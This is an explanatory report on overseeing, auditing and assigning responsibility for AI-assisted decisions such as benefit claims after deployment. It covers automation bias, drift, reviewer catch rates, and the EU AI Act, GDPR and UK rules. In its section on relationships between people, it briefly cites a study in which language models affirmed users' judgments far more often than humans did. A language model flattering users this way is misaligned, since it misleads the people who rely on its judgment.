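# Governing and auditing human-AI decision workflows after deployment

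## How human-AI decision workflows work and why they change after launch

From 2018, Dutch probation officers used OXREC, a tool that scores a person's risk of reoffending, when advising courts. Its software contained faults that the Inspectorate of Justice and Security made public only in 2026, in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("High-risk use of algorithms").

A human-AI decision workflow is a process in which an AI system's output and a person's judgment both shape a decision. It includes the surrounding rules, software and staffing, any of which can change the result. Organizations use such workflows to decide on social benefits, loans, job applications and medical diagnoses. Each workflow usually involves two organizations. The provider develops the AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own decisions. The reviewer is the person who sees the AI output in a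 single case and can accept or change it.

### A claim's path through a benefits office

The running example is an invented benefits office that decides 1,000 claims a day. A model from an outside vendor recommends granting or refusing each claim, and one of 20 caseworkers then decides. Each caseworker handles 50 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which leaves nine minutes per claim.

A claim starts as a form, some payslips, bank statements and the tax authority's records on the claimant. Software turns these into the variables that the model needs, which already involves judgments such as which month's income to count and how to handle a missing payslip. The model computes a score and converts it into a recommendation. The caseworker sees the recommendation, reads as much of the file as time allows, and grants or refuses the claim. Evidence about whether the decision was right may emerge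 much later, such as a successful appeal, an overpayment found by an inspector, or an eviction. The office learns of these outcomes late and unevenly, partly because claimants who are wrongly refused may give up instead of appealing, and those who are wrongly paid have little reason to report the error.

The caseworker's decision is less separate from the model's output than this sequence suggests. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, points out that a recommendation already contains a series of automated steps. The EDPS adds that a person who accepts a recommendation mainly because a machine produced it has in effect let the machine decide. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. *On the Quest for Effectiveness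 in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws on earlier psychological work that describes this bias as a shortcut, in which people rely on the output instead of looking for information and weighing it. Expertise gives limited protection, since wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate in a 2023 experiment that the EDPS cites.

Anchoring is the tendency for the first figure a person sees to pull their own later estimate towards it. Unlike automation bias, it can persist even when the person honestly checks the model's output. Suppose the income limit for a benefit is €1,200 a month and the model puts a claimant's irregular earnings at €1,400. A caseworker with automation bias copies the figure. A caseworker who anchors on it reads every payslip and arrives at €1,350, where a colleague who had never seen the model's figure would have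 arrived at €1,150. Both caseworkers refuse a claimant who qualifies, but the second one's file appears to show a careful review.

### Accountability and auditability

A workflow is accountable if an identified person or body must explain and justify its decisions to someone who can impose consequences. It is auditable if enough evidence exists for an outsider to reconstruct what was decided, by whom, with what system and why. For a workflow to be auditable, *AuditWeave* (2026) also requires the organization to be able to prove that nobody has altered the record. Some writers treat the two properties as one. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026), for instance, treats the ability to reconstruct decisions as part of what accountability provides. Keeping the two separate seems more useful, because an office can easily have one without the other.

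A benefits office is accountable if its director answers to a parliamentary committee that can have her dismissed. Its case system may still store only the final decision. If the committee then asks why the office refused 40 seasonal workers in March, the director can apologize, but she cannot find out what the model recommended, which version was running or whether anyone opened the payslips.

If the office had a perfect log of every input, score, version number and click, but its director no longer had a duty to answer for decisions, an investigator could reconstruct each refusal to the second and still find nobody who had to justify it. In this scenario, the vendor's contract states that the office makes all decisions, while the office manual tells caseworkers to follow the recommendation unless it is clearly wrong. No manager's job description mentions the model.

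Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, discuss a lender whose reviewer checks about 300 AI proposals a day. They argue that the lender is still responsible for the results, even when the reviewer has approved them. They also note that no court has yet divided responsibility between such a reviewer and the organization behind the system.

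### Three positions for the human

People can supervise an AI system from three positions, and the names for them are fairly settled. A person *in the loop* approves each decision, as the 20 caseworkers do. A person *on the loop* watches a process that runs by itself and steps in on exceptions. The benefits office would work this way if the model's decisions went out automatically and caseworkers saw only the claims that set off an alert, such as those with contradictory documents. A person *over the loop* sets the objectives and reviews aggregate results. A manager in this position might never open a file, but would look at refusal rates each month and decide whether the model stays in use. (The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* have "human-in-command" as the third term, which puts more weight on final authority.)

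Darapaneni and colleagues describe how each position fails in its own way. People in the loop start to rubber-stamp decisions when they are under pressure to get through cases. People on the loop lose attention over time, and frequent alerts wear them out. Supervisors over the loop learn of harm late, and harm to one individual may never show in the totals. An office can combine the positions according to what is at stake, but it then needs to be clear about who passes what to whom.

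Baum and Laux, whose taxonomy *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarizes, take a stricter view, in which only a person on the loop performs oversight. They base the distinction on the part the person plays in causing the result. Someone in the loop helps produce the output, which would not exist without their contribution, whereas someone on the loop stands outside the normal process and can correct its output. If that is right, a benefits office that cites its 20 caseworkers as its oversight is pointing to people who help produce the decisions, and somebody else needs to watch how the caseworkers and the model perform together.

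### The task layer and the oversight layer

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which Baum and Laux co-authored, builds a framework on a similar separation. The *task layer* includes the task, the AI system, the people who use it, and the organization around them. In the benefits office, these are deciding claims, the model, the caseworkers, and the rules and quotas they work under. The *oversight layer* covers watching the task layer and intervening in it, and has its own staff, tools and organization. The layers consist of roles, so one person can appear in both. A caseworker is in the task layer when she uses the recommendation to decide a claim, and in the oversight layer when she overrides the model and reports that it misreads a certain kind of payslip.

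The oversight layer has at least three parts, which the benefits office might fill as follows.

| Kind of oversight | Who does it | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Caseworkers and a senior colleague on call | The single claim | Override the recommendation, or hold the claim before the letter goes out |
| Systemic | An analyst and the model's technical owner | Refusals, overrides and appeals over weeks | Move the threshold, have the model retrained, change training or staffing |
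| Compliance | A compliance officer | Complaints and reports, set against the law and the vendor contract | Demand a correction, or suspend the model |

All three run the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. They also depend on each other for information, as a hiring example from Gaube and colleagues shows. An AI system transcribes video interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. Poor audio causes transcription errors, which are worse for applicants whose first language is not English and can lower their scores. A hiring manager who gets a warning about one recording can ignore that score and judge the applicant herself. She can't see that a whole group scores too low, but a technician with a dashboard can, and a compliance officer then has to judge whether the gap is a fairness problem.

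The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar, and its creators tried it by filling in a template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. The exercise exposed weak spots, such as a risk in the hiring case that it would be unclear which of two designated overseers was responsible. It did not measure whether organizations that adopt the framework make fewer wrong decisions.

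### Four sources of change

A workflow that performs well in its first week may not a year later. One reason is drift, a change over time in the cases, the system or the people that makes earlier test results unreliable. A change in the rules can also make them unreliable.

The best-known source of change after launch is a shift in the cases the workflow receives. Suppose a delivery company lays off its drivers and takes them back as contractors. The benefits office begins to receive claims with invoices instead of payslips, and the model's training data included few such claims. The model's recommendations get worse even though nobody has changed the software.

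Changes to the software often come from the vendor, sometimes with little notice. For example, caseworkers may have learned over months of use that the model misreads weekly payslips, so they check those carefully. If an update fixes that problem but introduces a new error with foreign pensions, the caseworkers may keep checking payslips and miss the new error. The EDPS *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises organizations to re-examine their oversight procedures at every update, because a change in the system's logic can make the reviewers' training obsolete.

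The people change too, even if the same 20 caseworkers keep their jobs. Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer can be effective only with the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to stay attentive) and the right intentions. Several of these can weaken after launch. After months of mostly correct recommendations, caseworkers learn that checking rarely finds an error. If the quota rises from 50 claims a day to 70, the time for each falls from nine minutes to less than six and a half. Skill declines most slowly. Gaube and colleagues describe a dilemma in which reliance on AI reduces the practice that maintains the expertise needed to oversee it. In the benefits office, a caseworker who joined after launch may never have decided a claim without a recommendation on the screen.

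Finally, a change in the rules can change which decisions are correct, even when the claims, software and caseworkers stay the same. If parliament raises the savings limit on January 1, a model trained on decisions made under the old limit will keep recommending refusal for people who now qualify.

These sources also reinforce each other. If caseworkers approve wrong refusals without careful review and the vendor later retrains the model on the office's past decisions, the training data will include those errors as examples of correct decisions.

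### Why testing the model before launch is not enough

Some arithmetic shows what a test of the model leaves out. Let *N* be the number of claims and *W* the number on which the model's recommendation is wrong. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that caseworkers correct, and *f* the false override rate, the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly change. Then

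wrong decisions = *W* × (1 − *c*) + (*N* − *W*) × *f*

Suppose a careful test before launch finds the model wrong on 10 percent of claims, so that *W* is 100 a day. If caseworkers catch 60 percent of those errors and wrongly override 2 percent of the correct recommendations, the office makes 40 + 18 = 58 wrong decisions a day. If they catch only 10 percent of the errors, it makes 90 + 18 = 108, more than the 100 the model would make without review. At this model error rate, review reduces wrong decisions only if the catch rate is more than nine times the false override rate, and testing the model alone before launch doesn't measure either of those rates.

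A better model can even make the office worse. Say that an update cuts the wrong recommendations from 100 to 60, and that caseworkers, seeing fewer mistakes, relax until they catch 20 percent where they used to catch 60. Wrong decisions rise from 58 to about 67 a day. (All these figures are invented, and how far catch rates really move is an empirical matter.)

The model's own error rate may not carry over to live use either. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, describes how the city built a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation and tested it with unusual care. The city first ran the model on about eleven months of recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants, and found that it wrongly flagged people of non-Western nationality almost twice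 as often as people of Western nationality. Developers reweighted the training data, and the gap nearly vanished. In a live pilot from June to August 2023, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that one would find something hardly changed. The city shelved the project that November.

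Lighthouse Reports can explain part of this. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", but the city's staff had flagged only about 7 percent of the population. Such a gap can greatly increase the share of flags that are wrong. Suppose a model flags 80 percent of the applications that deserve investigation and 20 percent of those that do not. If half of 1,000 applications deserve investigation, the model flags 400 correctly and 100 wrongly. If only 7 percent do, it flags 56 correctly and 186 wrongly, so more than three-quarters of its flags are mistakes. A higher threshold for flagging would have prevented much of this problem. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

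Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) conclude in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that tests before launch can find certain kinds of failure but cannot fully anticipate how an AI system will behave with real users and shifting data. They use a scheme from the US standards institute NIST that lists six things to monitor after launch. One of these is the interaction between people and AI, for which they say there are no good benchmarks.

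The benefits office could test the whole process before launch, with real caseworkers deciding real files. This would be well worth doing and would give a first estimate of *c* and *f*. But caseworkers in a trial have just finished their training, know that someone is watching, and have not yet seen six months of recommendations that were nearly always right.

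## Assigning responsibility for oversight

If the catch rate in the benefits office fell from 60 percent to 10 percent, nobody there would be responsible for noticing. To change this, the office has to assign each oversight task to a named post and make sure whoever holds the post has the information and power to do it.

### Who can be answerable

The provider can answer for the model's design, test results and updates, but it sees little of what happens to claimants. The deployer sets the caseload, writes the manual and makes the decisions, so it is usually legally responsible for them. But a large organization can lose a court case or pay compensation without anyone in it having to explain what went wrong, so individuals also have to be held responsible.

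Most of the people responsible for oversight work for the deployer. The executive owner is the senior manager who chose to use the model, controls its budget and can stop it. The reviewer is accountable for how carefully she reviews each case. Risk and compliance staff set conditions for using the model and check that the executive owner meets them. Internal auditors examine the work of all these people, and their audits are credible only if they report to someone else. Banks call a version of this separation the three-lines model. A company's board, or the minister in charge of a public body, is accountable for the decision to use AI at all and for whether the people below have the means to supervise it.

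Some organizations assign all of these oversight duties to one person. *Humans in the Loop*, from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), describes a trend among councils to designate one officer as the "human-in-the-loop" for an AI system. This is better than naming nobody, but an officer who reviews individual cases is badly placed to see patterns across thousands of them and can't credibly audit their own reviews.

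### A responsibility table for the benefits office

The office could divide the work as follows.

| Task | Who does it | What they need to be able to do | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide a claim | Caseworker | Override the model without asking permission | Team leader |
| Monitor the model and the caseworkers | Performance analyst | See all recommendations, decisions and appeals | Executive owner, with a copy of every report to the compliance officer |
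| Deal with the vendor | Contract manager | Demand test results and refuse an update | Executive owner |
| Suspend the model | Executive owner or compliance officer, each acting alone | Stop recommendations for all claims or for one group | Director |
| Restart the model | Director | Get written advice from both of them first | Parliamentary committee |
| Answer to claimants | Head of complaints | See the full record and reverse a decision | Director |
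| Check the checkers | Internal audit | Open any file, including the analyst's and the compliance officer's | Audit committee with outside members |

The executive owner chose the model and has to meet processing targets that depend on it, so she has reasons not to suspend it. Two people can therefore suspend it, and the analyst's figures also go to the compliance officer. Each post needs a deputy, since an update can go wrong while the holder is away.

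The power to suspend the model is of little use if the office cannot cope without it, so whoever holds that power also needs a plan for the backlog and a budget to carry it out. Suppose a claim takes a caseworker 15 minutes without a recommendation instead of nine. The 20 caseworkers can then decide only 600 of the 1,000 claims that arrive each day, and the backlog grows by 4,000 in two working weeks. Claimants waiting for rent money may suffer more from the delay than from the fault. If the fault affects only the 100 claims a day that involve foreign pensions, the office can suspend the model for those alone. This adds 600 minutes of work a day, enough time to decide about 40 claims without the model, and some overtime could cover it.

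A similar problem arises in the caseworker's row. Crick (2026) argues in *Human rights in the loop* that a reviewer needs real permission and practical power to act on her own judgment within the time she has. The table gives the caseworker permission, but her practical power depends on the quota, which somebody else sets, so the executive owner should also be accountable for the quota.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

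The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on organizations and lets each organization decide which staff carry them out. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists stand-alone uses that count as high-risk, including judging whether people qualify for public benefits.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under Article 14(4), these overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and stay aware of automation bias. After the sale, the provider must collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime under Article 72. Some of this data may come from deployers.

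The deployer has to make oversight happen. Under Article 26, it must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative, and it must tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them. It also has to monitor the system. If it has reason to think that normal use creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and notify the provider and the regulator. (Article 26 also covers log-keeping and incident reporting.)

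Article 27 also requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must cover how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it may harm and in what ways, and how human oversight will work. It must also set out what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and complaint procedures. The deployer must send the results to the regulator and update the assessment when it becomes out of date. For the benefits office, a responsibility table would supply much of the material on governance and complaints.

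Some problems fall between the two sets of duties. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. Article 72 requires the provider to monitor with data that deployers may or may not send. Suppose the vendor's instructions cover the model's accuracy but not overrides, and the office sends the vendor no override data. Both could argue that they had met their monitoring duties, although neither had measured the catch rate.

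*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the division of responsibility for mitigating automation bias as asymmetric. The provider has an explicit duty to enable awareness of the bias, which it might try to meet with an on-screen warning and a page in the training manual. Yet the office controls much of what makes caseworkers stop checking, such as a higher quota. Article 26 covers this only through general words like "support", and it is unclear whether a regulator would count an extra three minutes per claim as support.

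Under Article 25, a deployer can also become a provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, the benefits office might buy a general tool for summarizing documents and later use it to rank claimants by how likely they are to qualify. The vendor would then have to give the office technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the tool into a high-risk system. In that case, the office would still have a provider's duties but no right to the vendor's help.

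### When the duties start

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the stand-alone systems in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement covers Articles 14, 26 and 27. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but in practice it should start at the same time, because it concerns only high-risk systems and the rules that define those are also postponed. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans by September 2, 2027, only three months before the first deadline.

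The Act will apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design never changes.

The August 2030 date for this exception appears in Article 111(2), which deals with systems already on the market. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, accordingly describes it as a deadline for "legacy" systems. Some summaries make the exception look broader. The law firm Cooley lists August 2030 as the new deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives that date for "any type of AI system" intended for them.

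For the benefits office, the date the duties apply therefore depends on the model's history. If the office launches the model in 2027 and the vendor leaves its design unchanged, both have until August 2030 to comply. If the vendor significantly redesigns it in 2028, the duties apply from then. They apply immediately to a new model that first reaches the market in January 2028. But if the office buys a model in 2028 that the vendor has sold unchanged since 2026, it also has until August 2030, because the regulation's recitals (its explanatory preamble) use the date of the first sale of a given type and model.

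Under this arrangement, a vendor that significantly redesigns an old model for public authorities may have to take on its duties up to two years and eight months earlier, which gives it a reason to leave the design unchanged.

### The English duty to inquire

Older law may already require an official to do more than check the file. Huq (2026) makes this case for England in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*. Since February 2026, UK data protection law has given people specific safeguards against significant decisions based solely on automated processing, including a right to human intervention. Those safeguards do not apply if a human is meaningfully involved, so Huq turns to a duty that English judges developed long before AI.

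The Tameside duty requires a decision-maker to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock described it in a 1976 House of Lords case about schools. A newly elected council in Tameside wanted to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education minister judged the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to drop it. The House of Lords ruled against him. He knew about the teachers' threat but hadn't found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without them.

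Huq argues that if an AI recommendation materially influences an official's decision, reasonable inquiry has to cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the claimant's circumstances. An official who relies on the recommendation is treating it as information about the case, and its value depends on the system's training data, design and testing. The inquiry should go further when the official relies more on the system, and its extent also depends on what the statute requires.

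A caseworker with nine minutes for a claim can't test a model, but the legal duty falls on the public authority, which can have its analyst test the model and tell caseworkers where it is weak. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* likewise examines the Tameside duty as a way to challenge public bodies that fail to collect information about how their systems work as a whole.

The difficulty is that the courts require little inquiry from public authorities. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to look into and how far. To win, a claimant must show that no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had, because what was missing was so central that deciding without it was irrational. Showing that more inquiry would have been sensible is not enough.

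Huq's argument would have a good chance if an English authority had bought the benefits office's model on the strength of a brochure, never asked for an error rate and let its caseworkers follow nearly every recommendation. The case would be harder if the authority had obtained a test showing that the model is wrong on 10 percent of claims, but had never asked whether those errors fall mainly on seasonal workers. That question would plainly have been worth asking, yet a court could easily find the authority's inquiries adequate. *Balajigari* (2019) might not help the claimant much either. The Court of Appeal held there that having the relevant information matters more when an authority has wider discretion, and benefit rules often leave little.

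The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq discusses, doubts that the ordinary standard is enough. He argues for a more demanding duty where AI contributes significantly to a decision, or at least for closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because when an authority relies heavily on a system, the system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision. Huq seems right about what the duty covers, but his reply helps most against authorities that made almost no inquiry. It does not resolve Craig's worry about superficial inquiries.

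There is little case law to settle this. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) set out principles that might govern automation bias, but courts had not yet applied them to it. In *Struggling to combat the code*, Sinclair (2025) still lists how much courts should defer to AI predictions as an open question.

Claimants may do better relying on the statutory equality duty, which is more specific. In the 2020 *Bridges* case, discussed by the law firm Pinsent Masons, South Wales Police could not show that it had met this duty when it used face recognition at public events. Research had suggested that such technology was less accurate for ethnic minorities, and the force had not done enough to find out whether its own software was biased. A benefits claimant who suspects that the model treats an ethnic group worse could rely on the same duty. Seasonal workers as such are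 not a protected group under the Equality Act, so they would probably have to rely on *Tameside* instead.

### Blame without control, and errors without blame

Courts usually hold the organization accountable, but inside the organization, blame can fall on a person who had little power to control the automated system that failed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such a person. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest the failure takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organizations behind it.

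The caseworkers could easily end up in this role, because a caseworker's name is on each refusal. In the earlier figures, the model is wrong on 100 claims a day and caseworkers miss 40 of those errors. That is two a day for each of the 20 caseworkers, or about 440 in a year of 220 working days. After a scandal, an investigator could open any caseworker's files and find hundreds of wrong decisions with that caseworker's signature. Dismissing the caseworker would look like accountability, but the replacement would work with the same model, manual and quota.

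Philosophers have also worried that when a machine that learns causes harm, there may be nobody whom it would be fair to blame. Andreas Matthias described this "responsibility gap" in 2004. People are normally responsible for what they can foresee and control, but neither the maker nor the user of a learning system can fully predict its behavior. The gap can also lead to unfair blame, because an organization under pressure to blame somebody may pick the person whose name is on the file.

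An organization can assign oversight duties before anything goes wrong and hold people responsible for carrying them out, even if nobody could have predicted the particular error. Suppose an update causes a model that assesses benefit claims to misread foreign pensions, a fault nobody in the office could have foreseen. The analyst still had a duty to compare refusal rates across types of claim every week, and the executive owner had a duty to act on her warnings. If the analyst skipped the comparison, she is responsible for that. If she reported a jump in refusals and the executive owner kept the model running for two months, the executive owner is responsible for failing to act.

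This doesn't remove the gap completely. A claimant may still wrongly lose a month's income even when everyone does their job well. In that case, nobody seems to deserve blame, but the office still owes her the money and an explanation, which is probably enough for governance.

Assigning responsibility for oversight fails when the people responsible lack the means to carry out their duties. Splitting the work across separate contracts can cause this. Suppose one vendor supplies the software that reads documents and another supplies the model. The software records a weekly pension as a monthly one, and the model correctly applies the rules to the wrong figure. Neither vendor has broken its contract, because the software met its agreed accuracy rate and the model worked as specified, but nobody had the job of testing the two together.

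An analyst also can't do much about a hidden fault if she can't tell which version of the model is running or try out test claims on it. Making her responsible anyway only shifts the blame from the caseworker to another person with little control over the system. In *Bridges*, the manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the Court of Appeal held that this did not release the police from their own duty. A public body that signs a contract without access rights may therefore remain responsible for something it can't check.

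### What to put in the vendor contract

The AI Act gives an ordinary deployer only limited help with this. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 25(4) will require the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components to agree in writing on information and technical access. The 2026 amendments added fines for companies that ignore this requirement. The agreement would bind the model vendor and its suppliers. The benefits office, as a customer, will be entitled to instructions for use but will have to negotiate for most other things.

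Still, the list of what a vendor owes a customer that becomes a provider (documentation, known failures, and access for testing) is a good starting point for any customer. For the benefits office, the contract might include these terms:

- The vendor announces each update 30 days ahead, with a description of the changes and test results for both versions. Urgent security fixes can go in sooner, with notice the same day.
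- The office can run its own test claims on a new version before it goes live, and can keep or return to the old version for six months.
- The vendor discloses known weaknesses, and tells the office when another customer finds a fault that could affect its claims.
- The office can show technical documents to auditors, regulators and courts, with protection for trade secrets.
- One named party tests the whole chain from scanned document to recommendation, and every vendor has to help trace an error through it.

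The 30 days give the analyst time to test the new version and warn caseworkers about new weaknesses. The right to keep the old version matters because notice alone is of little use to an office that can't refuse the update.

A small office may struggle to get a vendor to accept responsibility. In its summary of *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, which often have less power and fewer resources. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent a harm to be responsible for it. That is sensible, but the responsible party won't always be the developer. For example, the vendor is best placed to fix a model that misreads a pension, but only the office can lower its own quota. Until the law changes, a small office may do better to buy jointly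 with others, or to avoid using a model for refusals if the vendor won't allow testing.

### Responsibilities that lapse in practice

Oversight also depends on things that even a complete table and a good contract leave out. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends largely on relationships between people. It draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology and policing develops through interaction with others. If so, a caseworker's ability to spot a wrong recommendation comes partly from her conversations with colleagues, the model's developers and claimants.

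AI may weaken those conversations. A caseworker who would once have asked a colleague about an odd payslip may accept a high-confidence score instead. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49 percent more often than humans did. That study was about chatbots, so its finding may not apply to a model that only recommends granting or refusing a claim. Her essay is theoretical and does not measure whether better relationships reduce wrong decisions. But it suggests some easy additions to the table. The office could hold a weekly meeting where caseworkers compare difficult claims, name a developer the analyst can call directly, and have the head of complaints tell caseworkers what claimants say went wrong.

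Responsibilities can also lapse because the model's role changes after approval. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach points out that a system can keep its approval, its documentation and its place on the risk register while people start using it for something else. A tool that a board approved as decision support determines the decision once everyone defers to it. A supplier's routine update may also alter the system's behavior without triggering a new review. The executive owner is then accountable for uses or behavior she never approved.

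Erpenbach wants boards to add a "functional continuity review", a periodic check that the system still influences the same decisions and carries the same risks as when they approved it. Boards could reopen the approval after a major update, a change of vendor or new connections to other software. She presents no evidence on how well such reviews work, and an office whose vendor updates the model weekly could hardly reopen the approval each time. A workable version would have the analyst screen every update and send only the material ones to the executive owner.

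Gradual changes are harder to catch this way because they don't come with an update. Suppose the director approved a model that caseworkers would "take into account", and a year later they follow it on 98 percent of claims. They may have stopped checking its output, or the model may be right more often. The director should ask whether the model is still only advisory, but she can do that only if the analyst's reports reach her.

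## Setting up human review that can change the outcome

Whether a model is still only advisory is also a legal question. EU and UK data protection law applies special safeguards only to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so the benefits office needs to know what a caseworker must do for her involvement to count as meaningful.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

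Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organization may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, it must provide safeguards, which usually include a way to get a human to intervene and to contest the decision.

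*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), quotes European guidelines under which an organization cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", so adding a signature is not enough. Dutch courts have had to decide whether human involvement was real. When drivers sued Uber for deactivating their accounts over suspected fraud, the company replied that a specialist team investigated such cases and that two employees had to agree. An Amsterdam district court accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal reversed the result in 2023 because Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the district court found that software alone had decided to dock drivers' pay for rides it classed as invalid.

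The Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for blocking drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. The facts made this an easier case than the one in 2023. In *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber is appealing. The company says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them, according to Hennis's *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026).

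The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in another way in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank turned her down. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because the agency would have made no decision and the bank could not explain the score. A claimant whose caseworker follows the model on 98 percent of claims could try the same argument, and the office would then have to show how the caseworker used the rest of the file.

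Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22 on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Under Article 22C, people can get information about a solely automated decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

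The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, explains that phrase in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should look at the decision while she can still change it, have the authority to do so, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant data. She should do this for every decision about a person, since occasional spot checks would leave some decisions unreviewed.

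The Joint Committee on Human Rights took a stricter position in September 2026. Crick reports that the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. This is hard to achieve because anchoring can affect even careful reviewers.

Practice seems to lag behind all of these tests. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organizations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

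### The gap for decisions that AI shapes

Human involvement determines whether the rules apply. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which announced the final Dutch guidance, confirms that a decision with significant human intervention falls outside Article 22. The UK provisions work the same way.

Suppose the same model wrongly recommends refusing two English claimants. Software refuses the first automatically, so she has all the rights in Article 22C. A caseworker refuses the second after reading the payslips and anchoring on the model's income figure. He can still appeal in the ordinary way, but he has no Article 22C rights, although the model may have determined the outcome just as much.

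This is defensible if caseworkers catch the model's errors, because a caseworker with real power to depart from the model is a safeguard who acts before harm happens. But the ICO's list doesn't require an office to find out whether its caseworkers catch errors, so an office could satisfy every item even if they caught only 10 percent of them.

The EU's AI Act narrows the gap a little. Once its high-risk rules apply, Article 86 will entitle people to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions, including those a person made based on its output. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) goes further. It covers technology that an organization uses to "materially influence" an important decision about someone, whether or not a person makes the final choice.

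The rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted in November 2026 also shift the burden of proof. Staney (2026) explains in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the rules presume a score or recommendation influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw it before or while deciding. An employer can rebut this with evidence that the manager independently analyzed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Past decisions that went against the output also help. In the rules' example, an employer can probably rebut the presumption if the manager interviews every candidate and reviews their work samples, but can't if the manager hires the top name on a ranked list. The rules are not final, and a court order has paused enforcement while the AI company xAI challenges the law.

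California's requirement for dismissals and discipline is weaker. From July 2027, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), an employer that relies primarily on an automated system must have a person corroborate its output before acting on it. "Corroborate" is a poor choice of word because it may lead a manager to look for evidence that the system is right.

### What the reviewer needs

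Sterz and colleagues treat all four of their conditions (power, knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions) as necessary, so more of one cannot make up for a lack of another. For example, more training doesn't help a caseworker if the override button doesn't work. An office has to arrange much the same things to meet the legal tests.

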